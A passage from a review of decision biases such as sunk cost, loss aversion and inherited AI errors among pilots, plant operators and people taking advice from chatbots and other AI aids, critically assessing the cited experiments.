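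The pilots gave their estimates after making their decision, which weakens the evidence. Someone who has just flown on through poor visibility has a reason to remember it as better than it was, so the decision may have changed the pilot's memory of the weather rather than resulting from a misjudgment of it. Asking for an estimate before the decision would help separate these possibilities, though it might also prompt pilots to think harder about the weather.

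Both groups overestimated the cloud base by about 2,200 feet. *Pilot Weather Assessment*, another simulator study, found that pilots tended to overestimate cloud height when visibility was good, which may explain such errors. Pilots with an instrument rating were no better at judging cloud height than those without one, and were worse at judging visibility.

Gradual changes seem to be especially hard to notice. Saxton describes a study by Burian, Orasanu and Hitt in which pilots more often continued with their plans when the weather got worse slowly. The least experienced quarter were also more likely to continue than the most experienced quarter. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiment, where the pilots who continued tended to be better qualified. Experience may make pilots both better at recognising bad weather and more willing to fly in it.

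Misjudgment could also explain why pilots flew on for longer when they met bad weather early. They had just received a forecast of good weather, so they may have expected the bad patch to end soon and flown on to look around. Later in the flight, they could more easily dismiss the forecast as out of date. Saxton suggests that pilots anchor on the forecast. But a recent forecast deserves more weight than an old one, so relying on it more isn't necessarily biased. This explanation also doesn't fit all of Saxton's results, since pilots without a bonus flew on for slightly less time when they met the weather early.

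### When being nearly there is a good reason

Pilots late in a flight usually have less distance left to fly, so even if they were consistently more likely to fly on, that would not prove they were committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

Suppose two pilots meet poor visibility that extends to their destination. One has 20 miles to go and the other has 80. If each mile carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal crash, the first pilot faces a 0.1% risk and the second a 0.4% risk. Both should probably turn back if they are on a pleasure trip and the air behind them is clear. But if they are carrying a liver for a dying patient, it could make sense for the first to continue and the second to divert. Neither has to consider the miles already flown. If visibility is also poor behind them, the destination may be the nearest safe place to land.

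To isolate the effect of sunk costs, researchers would therefore have to keep the distance ahead the same. They could give every pilot 20 miles to go, after half had flown 30 miles and the other half 180. The weather, the age of the forecast and the options for diverting would also have to match. If the pilots who had flown 180 miles continued more often, sunk costs would be a much better explanation, although tiredness would have to be ruled out too. In Saxton's experiment, the pilots who met the weather late did not continue for longer, even though they had flown further and had less distance left, either of which should have made them do so.

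When the second mate called the captain for the last time, El Faro was still more than 500 miles from San Juan, and the hurricane was in between. But the captain believed he was nearly past the storm. If it had been as far north as he expected, a few more hours would have put the ship safely behind it, and carrying on would have been much easier to defend.

Why people continue with a plan also affects how an aid could help them. If a pilot is misjudging the visibility, an accurate, current reading might be enough. A pilot who knows how bad the weather is but can't bear to waste the flight, or who sees diverting as a loss, would need a different kind of help. El Faro's captain had a forecast on his screen, but he also needed to know how old it was and how wrong it might be.

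## Bidding software and chatbot advice: can a machine reduce sunk-cost errors?

The distance already flown had no consistent effect on pilots in simulators, and the sunk-cost effect is hard to establish in other settings too. If the effect is small, a machine can't reduce it by much.

In the classic study, *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. Buyers who had paid more went to more plays over the next six months.

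Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the sunk-cost effect "empirically elusive". They point out that a discount on theatre tickets may suggest the plays aren't very good, which would also reduce attendance. Later field experiments with discounts on mosquito nets, water purification and tutorials found no effect, possibly because people who get a discount feel they are already ahead and have no loss to recover. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which some people paid enough to feel they had lost money.

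In the experiment, 1,806 US adults earned money in a short game and then bought a ticket to a second one, in which they counted zeros for pay that fell with each round. They could stop whenever they liked. The ticket price was set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Participants knew it was random, so they could not use it to judge how good the game was. They had also heard that the average bonus was $4. To reach that average, someone who paid $2.50 had to play for about 19 minutes, much longer than someone who paid $0.50.

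People with the most expensive ticket played 1.1 minutes longer than people with the cheapest, and the average playing time was 13.7 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 2.3 minutes, so the true effect could be zero. The difference was slightly larger and clearer among people who correctly recalled the ticket price and the average bonus.

In the second experiment, a browser extension made 410 YouTube users wait 0, 5 or 10 seconds before they could skip an advertisement. Across 11,328 videos, users with the 10-second wait spent about 7 seconds longer on advertisements than users with no wait, but they did not watch the videos for longer. They were also 5 percentage points more likely to leave before the video began. Leaving can be sensible, because the user can still avoid the rest of the wait.

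### Handing the bidding to software

Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2012), in *Beating Irrationality*, looked for the sunk-cost effect in about 7,000 pay-per-bid auctions on a German website. Each bid cost a nonrefundable 50 cents. A bid usually raised the price by 1 cent and added 10 to 20 seconds to the countdown. The last person to bid before the countdown ended won. In most auctions, losing bidders could still buy the product at a fixed price, minus the bidding fees they had already paid.

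The researchers counted this purchase as irrational if the product was cheaper elsewhere even after that deduction. They used the price the site paid other online retailers for the product as the price elsewhere.

People could bid by hand or use a bidding agent, a program that placed a set number of bids within a set price range. The agent followed fixed rules and was not AI. The person still decided whether to buy the product after losing the bidding.

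The main analysis covers 230 people who faced 3,153 such decisions and overpaid 240 times. Herrmann and colleagues used the number of bids to measure money spent, but had no direct measure of effort. They reasoned that people who placed the same number of bids had spent the same money, whether they bid by hand or used an agent, so any remaining difference between the two groups must come from the time, effort and emotion that bidding by hand involves.

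Each extra bid raised the odds of overpaying by about 10% for people who bid by hand and 5% for agent users. At 67 bids, the average among people who bought, the odds were almost nine times as high for hand bidders as for agent users. But at least three-quarters of the decisions involved 11 bids or fewer, and in that range the odds estimated by the model were higher for agent users. The researchers consider this unimportant because so few of those agent users bought anything.

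The site deducted bidding fees from the purchase price, so the link between money spent and buying may partly reflect the lower price rather than sunk costs. Suppose a product costs 400 euros on the site and 350 elsewhere. After 10 bids, a losing bidder can buy it for 395 euros, which is 45 more than elsewhere. After 67 bids, the price is 366.50 euros, which is 16.50 more. Someone who hasn't checked other shops, or doesn't want to, therefore has a better reason to buy after 67 bids than after 10.

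The deduction doesn't explain the difference between hand bidders and agent users, since both received it. But people who chose the agent already differed in their experience with the site and their familiarity with the technology. To account for this, Herrmann and colleagues compared each person's behaviour across auctions and, separately, matched agent users with similar hand bidders. Both methods gave much the same result.

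Neither method measures how much someone wanted a particular product. A person might bid by hand for a phone they really want, and let the agent bid for a toaster they would take only if it were cheap. They would be more willing to overpay for the phone regardless of how much effort they had put into bidding. Randomly assigning people to use the agent or bid by hand would solve this, and the researchers recommend such experiments.

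### Four biases and a chatbot

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, did use random assignment. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online trial that August with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. BIT divided them into four groups:

- One had no chatbot.
- One could ask a chatbot for advice.
- One had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering, which BIT calls having the advice "shown".
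- One also had to send a message, but the chatbot asked questions to make them reflect instead of giving answers.

The chatbot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the sunk-cost scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. Half had paid a non-refundable 300 dollars (or pounds), while the other half had paid a non-refundable 30 and still owed 270.

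To test anchoring, participants were shown a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated how many babies are born in the US each day. Another scenario tested outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. In this scenario, participants had driven a passenger to the airport on the route that was less often late, and either arrived on time or got stuck. They then chose a route for the next trip.

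The last scenario tested the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar one look better. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one that included print. Some also saw a print-only subscription at the higher price. The table gives the size of each effect, based on BIT's regressions.

| Effect | No chatbot | On request | Shown | Reflective |
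|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: increase in choosing the hotel after paying 300 | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Anchoring: increase in the median estimate with the higher number | 24,000 births | 10,000 | 2,000 or less | 20,000 |
| Outcome bias: increase in choosing the worse route after a bad trip | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy: fall in choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

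For sunk costs, only the group shown advice differed significantly from the group without a chatbot. But the 29-point gap is probably not all due to sunk costs. People who had paid 30 would save 270 by switching to the library, while people who had paid 300 would save nothing, so even someone who ignored past spending would have a stronger reason to switch after paying 30. A better design would have made the hotel fully paid for in both versions, at 30 or at 300.

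The chatbot may also have narrowed the gap by telling people that the library was the better choice, without changing how they thought about sunk costs. Among people who had paid 300, the share choosing the hotel was about 52% without a chatbot and 32% with advice shown. Among those who had paid 30, it was 23% and 16%. If the advice had persuaded a third of the people in each group who would otherwise have chosen the hotel, the gap would have fallen from 29 points to about 20.

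The anchoring result is even simpler to explain, because people probably took the answer from the chatbot. The true figure is about 9,900 births a day, and people who were shown advice gave median estimates of roughly 8,800 after the low number and 9,700 after the high one. Getting the answer this way is useful, but the chatbot replaced people's own estimates, while the AI that rated the asking prices of used cars helped people judge the anchor.

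The chatbot's advice made the decoy effect worse. In its own testing, BIT found that the chatbot could correctly identify the decoy and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote.

Many people also dropped out. Only 70% of the group with advice shown and 65% of the reflective group finished, compared with 94% of the group without a chatbot. Those who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that, in the worst case, the dropouts could greatly shrink or even reverse some of the results.

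Any benefit from the chatbot did not clearly last once the advice stopped. After removing the chatbot, BIT asked people whether they would see a film with terrible reviews. In the scenario, half had already bought a non-refundable ticket, while the others would still have to pay. The sunk-cost effect did not differ significantly between the original experimental groups. The scenario has the same flaw as the hotel one, but the chatbot had apparently not taught people a rule they could apply by themselves.

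### Is the adviser affected too?

A chatbot can't be relied on to correct sunk-cost errors if it makes them itself. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a classic experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more in a failing plan because of what one has already invested. The model chose which of a company's two divisions would receive 10 million dollars, was told how that division had performed, and then split another 20 million between the two.

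After bad results, the model gave an average of 4.65 million to the division it had chosen itself and slightly more, 5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the choice. People in the original experiment, by contrast, invested most when they were responsible for a choice that had gone badly.

As an adviser, the model never supported an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division, but the paper doesn't clearly define support. On one reading, the model also rejected 87% of proposals to move the money to the other division, so the result may only reflect a tendency to reject either plan.

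Two models deciding as equals escalated in 99.2% of 251 trials, compared with 46.2% of 249 trials when one model decided and the other advised. These figures need checking. The paper also gives 46.2% and 99.2% as the average shares of the money that went to one division in the two groups, but it gives 48.7% as the average for both groups together, which is impossible for groups of nearly equal size.

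In the last test, Barkett and colleagues combined several pressures. They told the model that it was an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years, was getting divorced and had a child's university fees to pay. The model gave that division 69% of the money on average. But the executive also held stock options tied to the division, a selfish reason to support it that is unrelated to sunk costs. The test had no version without these pressures for comparison.

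Two studies from 2026 found little or no effect on choices. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, scenarios with and without a past investment. In each of 12 conditions, the past investment changed how often the model continued the project by at most 2 percentage points. The test was easy because the scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective.

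*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option. In all 2,000 responses, Jev chose not to invest. But mentioning past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to about 6 or 7% in the original scenario, and from 0% to about 9% in an edited one. A shift of that size could change a closer decision, or mislead an operator who sees the probability as well as the recommendation.

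Other results are less reassuring. *CogBias* (2026) cites an evaluation in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when someone mentioned sunk costs. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested models that had to search a set of documents for an answer. They began some searches with a record of ten steps along a dead end, and others with a record of ten irrelevant steps. The dead-end record made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next, the most affected, switched in 23.5% of cases instead of 87%, while the other models still switched more than 80% of the time.

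This may not be a sunk-cost effect. Xiao and Yu detected no difference between describing the earlier work as the model's own and describing it as someone else's. The models may have just continued the earlier pattern, which would be closer to anchoring. Either way, an aid that has spent an hour investigating the wrong fault may give poor advice on whether to drop it. An operator could get a second diagnosis by giving a new session the readings but not the earlier work.

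### Time invested in the aid itself

None of these studies tested operators who had spent time learning or setting up an aid and then had to decide whether to keep using it. In the auction study, which comes closest, Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people who placed 21 bids or fewer with the agent were more likely to overpay because of the effort of setting it up. But they did not measure that effort, and setup required only a number of bids and a price range. When they compared bids for the same product, people bidding by hand overpaid more than four times as often as agent users, even though the matched pairs averaged only about five bids.

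Operators who keep a familiar aid may also have good reasons. A plant crew that has used a diagnostic aid for two years knows which faults it tends to get wrong, and would have to learn this again with a new one. To isolate sunk costs, researchers could train all operators equally, then have half of them spend an afternoon configuring an aid while the others receive it ready to use. Everyone would then be offered a more accurate aid that works the same way and needs no setup. If the operators who had configured their aid refused the new one more often, the afternoon they had spent would be a likely reason. People in the lottery experiment similarly kept the worse ticket after working for it.

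## Loss aversion: diverting, shutting down and handing a task to an AI

An operator who ignores sunk costs can still misjudge future losses. Diverting a flight or shutting down a plant usually means accepting a certain loss now to avoid the risk of a much larger one later. When people refuse to do this, prospect theory mostly explains their refusal by something other than loss aversion, even though loss aversion seems the obvious explanation.

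### Loss aversion and the curve

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argue that people normally judge a small win or loss as a change from a reference point, not by the total wealth it would leave them with. In 1992 the same two psychologists estimated a formula for how much an outcome x matters to a typical person:

value = x^0.88 if x is a gain

value = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

A loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) cite a later analysis of 607 estimates in which the average was slightly lower, between 1.8 and 2.1.

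The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra unit matters a little less than the one before. A loss of 100 feels only about 7.6 times as bad as a loss of 10. This makes a gamble on a large loss look better than it should next to a smaller, certain loss. For gains, the same exponent favours the certain option.

Loss aversion matters most when a gamble mixes a gain with a loss, like the reroute with equal chances of arriving 12 minutes early or 10 minutes late. By the formula, the gain is worth 8.9 and the loss counts as 17.1, so the pilot refuses. The pilot would accept only if the possible early arrival were about 25 minutes or more. Without the 2.25 multiplier on losses, the loss would count as only 7.6 and the pilot would accept the original offer.

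### Whether to shut down a plant

Suppose an aid advises a plant operator to shut down, which will certainly cost 10. Continuing has a 12% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. The expected cost of continuing is 12, so shutting down is cheaper on average.

If the operator compares both options with a normal day's running, both are losses. Without the 2.25 multiplier, the shutdown counts as 10^0.88, or 7.6, and continuing counts as 0.12 × 100^0.88, or 6.9, so continuing looks better. The multiplier applies to both numbers and doesn't change which is smaller. An operator with no loss aversion would make the same mistake, because the curve causes it.

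Now suppose the operator judges each option by how much it saves compared with the worst outcome. Shutting down saves 90 for certain, which is worth 90^0.88, or 52.4. Continuing has an 88% chance of saving 100, which is worth 0.88 × 100^0.88, or 50.6. The operator shuts down, although the possible outcomes and their odds are the same as before.

The operator might also take the aid's advice as the starting point. Continuing then offers an 88% chance of gaining 10 and a 12% chance of losing 90. The gain is worth 6.7 and the loss counts as 14.2, so the operator shuts down. In this version loss aversion decides the choice, because without the multiplier of 2.25 on losses, the loss would count as only 6.3 and the operator would narrowly prefer to continue.

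The table shows how high the risk of losing 100 must be before the operator shuts down.

| What the operator compares the outcomes with | Shuts down if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing (lowest expected cost) | 10% |
| Normal running | 13% |
| The worst outcome | 9% |
| Shutting down, as the aid advised | 6% |

These differences are fairly small. An operator who keeps the plant running at a 40% risk must have some other reason, such as not believing the aid. The calculation also leaves out another part of prospect theory, people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. An operator who treated the 12% as 14% would shut down even when comparing the options with normal running.

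### When overruling the aid feels costly

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which an aid's recommendation becomes the reference point. In the model, people feel worse about a mistake if they made it against the aid's advice.

Without that extra cost, people should choose the safe option if the probability of trouble is above

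c1 / (c1 + c2)

where c1 is the cost of playing safe unnecessarily and c2 is the cost of taking the risk when they should have played safe. In the plant example, an unnecessary shutdown costs 10. Failing to shut down when necessary costs 90 more than shutting down would have, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%.

Suppose the aid advises a shutdown, and being wrong after overruling it would feel like an extra loss of 100. The threshold for shutting down falls to 10/(10 + 90 + 100), or 5%. An operator who puts the risk at 7% after considering both the gauges and the aid's advice will now shut down, accepting a loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 7.

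The same thing can happen when the aid advises continuing. If an unnecessary shutdown against its advice would feel like an extra loss of 10, the threshold for shutting down rises to 20/110, or about 18%. An operator who puts the risk at 15% will then continue. If the gauges correctly indicate danger, this is a commission error that can be explained without anchoring or inattention.

Loss aversion is only one possible source of the extra cost; McLaughlin and Spiess also mention audits and the fear of repercussions. An operator who really would lose their job for wrongly overruling the aid isn't biased in following it, even if following it is bad for the plant. Changing how the company treats such mistakes would probably help more than training the operator to think about losses differently.

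McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people are reluctant to overrule a safe recommendation, the aid should make that recommendation less often. But their model assumes that people know how the aid decides. An operator who didn't know about the change could take the lack of a warning as a sign that the plant was safe.

They also suggest that the aid give no recommendation when it is least certain. This loses some information, but leaves people free to use what they know without the extra penalty for disagreeing. In a control room, the aid would need to display "don't know". In Skitka's experiment, students often missed events that the monitor failed to announce, so operators could easily take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

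McLaughlin and Spiess use a mathematical model to show how loss aversion could make people follow an aid too often, but they don't test these results on people.

### Holding off emergency cooling at Davis-Besse

A real decision between a certain loss and a gamble arose at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 9 June 1985, though no AI was involved. The reactor had shut down automatically, but its core was still producing heat, and several failures had cut off the water to the two steam generators that normally remove this heat. The generators boiled almost dry within minutes.

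The crew could also cool the core by pumping water into the reactor and letting hot water out through open valves. This would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and kept the plant shut for days of cleaning. One operator called it a drastic action.

According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), an operator recommended this method when the water leaving the reactor reached 591°F, about 40 degrees above normal. The operations superintendent told the shift supervisor by phone to prepare for it if a pump wasn't supplying a steam generator within a minute. The supervisor, who "appreciated the economic consequences", waited for workers to restart the pumps by hand. They succeeded a few minutes later, and the plant suffered no major damage.

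The supervisor's choice resembles the version of the plant example in which the operator compares every outcome with normal running. Emergency cooling meant a certain loss, while waiting might have avoided that loss but risked a much worse one. If he was biased, the curvature of the value function explains his choice better than the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 does.

But the crew also lacked information. The procedure required emergency cooling once both steam generators were dry, which could mean a water level below 8 inches. The gauge covered 0 to 250 inches, so a level that low was hard to read, and the display that should have shown it clearly was out of service. The operators therefore didn't know that the procedure now required emergency cooling.

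Waiting may also have been reasonable. The supervisor could still start emergency cooling later, and the workers might fix the pumps at any moment. He had practised the method in a simulator, trusted it, and said he would have used it if necessary. Sensible people often delay an expensive step that can wait, so whether he was right to wait depends mainly on how long he could safely have delayed emergency cooling. We can't determine that from his awareness of the cost.

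More than twenty years later, the commission still used the case in training. In its course manual, *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), it expected trainees to be able to explain why an operator or supervisor may be reluctant to use this kind of cooling. The regulator evidently thought other operators or supervisors might share the reluctance. But neither document can show how common it is, or how much of it comes from a bias.

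### Pilots who see diverting as a loss

In *"Pressing On" Into Deteriorating Conditions* (1995), O'Hare and Smitheram asked pilots whether they would continue a flight into worsening weather, presenting the same decision in terms of either losses or gains. Pilots who saw it in terms of losses chose to continue more often.

This supports prospect theory's claims that people judge outcomes from a reference point and take more risks to avoid a certain loss. It doesn't support loss aversion in particular, because if diverting is a certain loss and continuing risks a larger one, the 2.25 weight on losses applies to both options and cancels, as it did in the plant.

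Framing is also a cleaner test than distance flown, because distance changes other things too. But no aid advised the pilots, so the experiment can't show whether a recommendation to divert would have changed how they framed the decision.

A more recent questionnaire suggests that framing may matter less in familiar situations. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave 36 professional pilots two abstract problems about saving lives. All the pilots chose to gamble when the problem described guaranteed deaths, and 43% did when it described guaranteed rescues. That percentage doesn't match a whole number of pilots out of 36, so some answers may be missing. Among 36 people with no flying experience, 65% gambled when deaths were guaranteed and 47% when rescues were.

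The same pilots never chose the risky option in three flying scenarios, which involved switching off the weather radar, continuing despite a risk of serious failure, and flying through a storm that could damage the aircraft. De Morais and colleagues attribute this to expertise and a strong safety culture.

That may be right, but pilots know what they are supposed to answer when asked about switching off the weather radar. The researchers also didn't present each flying scenario as both a gain and a loss, so they couldn't measure the effect of framing there. A closer decision, such as whether to divert with fuel for one more approach, would be a better test. Pilots might also behave differently with passengers waiting and a schedule to keep.

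### Choosing a person over a better algorithm

Losses might also affect whether people hand a task to an AI. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 after finding that people used a superior algorithm less once they had seen it make mistakes. Bizer and colleagues explain that people also forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's.

Some loss of trust after a mistake is sensible. In the Berlin plant experiments, students who had seen the aid fail early were much better at catching a later error. Losing trust becomes a bias when people abandon an algorithm that still does better than the alternative. Algorithm aversion may be one reason air traffic controllers rejected their own solutions.

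*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* (Bockstedt and Buckman, 2025) tested whether the framing of pay could reduce algorithm aversion. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred a human assistant to an AI, even after the AI had outperformed the human. When they instead started with money and lost some for poor performance, they handed the task to human and AI assistants at similar rates. The result held across different levels of task difficulty and amounts of money.

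People can still choose badly after losing their preference for the human. If the AI is clearly better, those who care only about the money should prefer it, not treat the two alike. Bockstedt and Buckman also provide evidence that the threat of loss increased participants' situational awareness, and that this drove the effect. If so, the loss frame worked by making people pay more attention, and other ways to get their attention might work too.

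Bizer and colleagues expected a similar result but found the opposite. They gave 200 German students a tedious coding task, then had them choose between an investment algorithm and a human expert. Half of the students received 5 euros in banknotes for the coding task and had a 30% chance of losing 3 euros if they chose the algorithm, or a 40% chance if they chose the expert. The other half received 2 euros and had a 70% chance of gaining 3 more with the algorithm, or a 60% chance with the expert.

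Students in both groups could finish with either 2 or 5 euros, and they were more likely to get 5 if they chose the algorithm. The algorithm paid 4.10 euros on average and the expert paid 3.80. Yet 23 of the 100 students who faced a loss chose the expert, compared with 9 of the 100 who could make a gain. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 24 percentage points).

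Loss aversion can't explain why anyone chose the expert. Both options had the same two outcomes, and the algorithm made the better one more likely. The algorithm's advantage under the value formula is 0.26 in the gain version and 0.59, or 2.25 times as large, in the loss version. Loss aversion should therefore have made the algorithm more attractive to students who faced a loss.

Bizer and colleagues suggest that losing hard-earned money felt more serious, and cite earlier experiments in which algorithm aversion was more common when decisions had more serious consequences. That would be worrying for operators, because people would be more likely to reject a better aid when more was at stake.

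But some students may have misread the question. The better option had the higher percentage in the gain version (70% instead of 60%) but the lower one in the loss version (30% instead of 40%). A student who skimmed the page and picked the higher number would have chosen the algorithm in the first case and the expert in the second. The experiment also had no group that chose between two humans with those odds. If 23% of such a group had also picked the worse option, the algorithm would not explain the result.

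### Working with an AI under the threat of loss

Other experiments looked at how people work with an AI once they have one. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023), 397 online participants turned two dials to find the best-scoring of 576 combinations. They could learn a combination's score only by trying it. They did two rounds alone, then two in which an AI controlled one of the dials. Some participants saw their scores as points gained and others as points lost.

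With the AI, participants in the loss frame submitted about 20 fewer settings over the two rounds than they had alone, while those in the gain frame submitted about 6 fewer. Only the loss group's scores clearly fell, by roughly 5%. Gurney and colleagues conclude that some people, particularly in the loss frame, trusted the AI too much.

Over-reliance could explain this result. Tiredness is a weaker explanation, because participants' searching dropped sharply only once they had the AI. But participants in the loss frame had searched more when working alone, so they had more room to cut back, and they may have ended up searching about as much as the gain group.

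Trying fewer settings was also partly sensible. On each turn the AI compared two combinations, one with its dial's old setting and one with a new setting, so fewer turns didn't necessarily mean less searching. The AI was a simple program that sometimes accepted a worse setting to explore. Participants didn't know how it worked, and may have expected it to do the fine-tuning they had stopped doing. If so, they guessed wrong about the AI, and not necessarily because of loss aversion.

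Haduong and Smith (2024) report in *Raising the Stakes* that the threat of loss improved people's use of AI advice. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. In the first experiment, 40 people received fixed pay and 45 had a bonus that shrank with each mistake. A mistake cost 10 cents out of a dollar for half of the reviews and 80 cents out of two dollars for the rest.

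People facing the larger penalty switched to correct AI advice more often than people on fixed pay. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.023 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Compared with people on fixed pay, those facing the larger penalty were no better at resisting wrong advice, and those facing the smaller penalty were slightly worse.

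Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, about the same as guessing. The AI was no help overall, because the researchers had chosen reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. In a second experiment, which added explanations of the AI's answers, the benefit of the larger penalty was no longer significant.

The larger penalty may also have been a weak incentive. Three mistakes on the eight reviews used up the whole bonus, so a participant who guessed had about a one in seven chance of keeping any of it.

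The study can't isolate loss aversion because it had no group that earned a bonus for each correct answer. People on fixed pay earned the same however they answered, so any difference could come from tying pay to accuracy rather than from loss aversion. Haduong and Smith measured participants' willingness to take risks with a standard set of gambles, but it barely predicted how they used the advice. Those gambles involve only gains, so they don't measure loss aversion.

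### Why the results conflict

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because someone can readily hand a task to an AI and then supervise it badly. A loss frame could therefore reduce algorithm aversion, as Bockstedt and Buckman found, and also lead people to put too little effort into working with the AI, as Gurney and colleagues suggest. A plant manager who wants operators to accept a new aid might see the first effect as a success and miss the second.

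Bockstedt and Buckman's results are harder to reconcile with those of Bizer and colleagues, because both studies offered a choice between a human and a better machine. One difference is that Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred the human when they could earn money, so that preference had plenty of room to shrink. In Bizer and colleagues' German experiment, 91% of the students already chose the algorithm in the gain version, so that share had little room to rise.

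In both studies, the threat of loss also made people treat the human and the machine more alike. Worrying about losses could have this effect by making people choose less consistently. Bockstedt and Buckman's evidence of greater situational awareness counts against this explanation for their own results, but the explanation could still apply to the German students, who had to work out that a lower percentage was better.

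What people knew about the assistants may matter too. The German students read the exact odds, so they had nothing more to learn by paying attention. People who have to judge an assistant by its past performance could benefit from being more alert, because they might notice how well it had done.

A third study, by Lin and colleagues in 2023, fits neither pattern. According to Bizer and colleagues, it found that gains and losses had different effects on trust in a human's recommendation but not on trust in a computer's. It would be a mistake to design an aid around any one of these studies, because one found less algorithm aversion under the threat of loss, one found more, and one found no change in trust in the computer.

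A better experiment would offer everyone the same two assistants, with identical records, and randomly choose which one to call the algorithm. It would state the chance of success in both the gain and loss versions, so that a higher number was always better. Researchers could also measure each person's loss aversion beforehand, using gambles that mix gains with losses. If the most loss-averse people changed their choices most when the frame changed, loss aversion would be a much better explanation than confusion or closer attention.

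Researchers could test plant operators in a simulator and vary only the wording of the aid's advice. Half the operators would read that a shutdown costs 10 and that continuing has a 12% chance of costing 100. The others would read that a shutdown saves 90 and that continuing has an 88% chance of saving 100. If the first group kept the plant running more often, the curve would be the likely cause. To test loss aversion itself, the researchers would need a decision in which the operator could gain as well as lose, such as whether to try a new control setting that might raise output or spoil a batch.

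## Medical classification after the AI is removed: how long the errors last

Most of the experiments so far, including the one that put pathologists under time pressure, measured how people responded to advice on one or two occasions. But an operator may use the same aid for years, so it matters whether a bias lasts. Lasting can mean that the bias returns each time the aid gives advice, that it persists despite attempts to get rid of it, such as warnings and practice, or that people keep making the aid's mistakes after it is switched off. In the last case, the operator is a poor backup when the aid breaks down.

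### Making the AI's mistake without the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether errors outlive the aid. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. In one version of the instructions, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. (Half of the participants had the colours the other way round.)

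A simulated AI labelled each sample "positive" or "negative". It was always right except on samples that were 40% dark, which it always called positive although they were negative. These made up 10 of the 60 samples in the first two experiments, so the AI was right 83% of the time.

In the first experiment, 85 students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for 84 students without it. The other two experiments added a phase without the AI. In the second, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI and 99 classified them without it, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. In the third, 98 people classified 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it, while 99 people did so in the reverse order.

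In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 86 medical students, half of whom had the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the 40% samples.

| Experiment | With the AI | After its removal | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7% |
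| 2025, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% in both phases |

After the AI was removed, people still classified at least 95% of the other kinds of sample correctly, so they were looking at the images but repeating the AI's particular mistake. How often they repeated it varied widely from person to person. In the third experiment, the average was 33%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some participants must have made the mistake on most samples of the kind the AI had misclassified, and others on hardly any.

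Practicing without the AI did not protect people when they later used it, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who first classified 40 samples alone made few errors, but once they had the AI they misclassified 37% of the 40% samples, the same rate as people who had it from the start. In both the second and third experiments, people who started with the AI made more errors on the later 40% samples than on the earlier ones while they were using it.

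It is much less clear how long the errors last, because participants began working alone straight after using the AI. Two later experiments of the same design lasted 13 to 14 minutes on average, so participants were working without the AI within minutes of using it. The 2023 paper nevertheless describes an influence on behaviour "in the long term". Vicente and colleagues are more careful in the 2025 study and call for tests after a longer gap.

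### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tried to reduce these errors with a short message before the task. In the first of three experiments, 64 students read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read neither message. The other two experiments were run online with 198 and 243 people, and the warned groups read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was always wrong.

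| Warning | With the AI: warned | With the AI: not warned | After removal: warned | After removal: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| General warning | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
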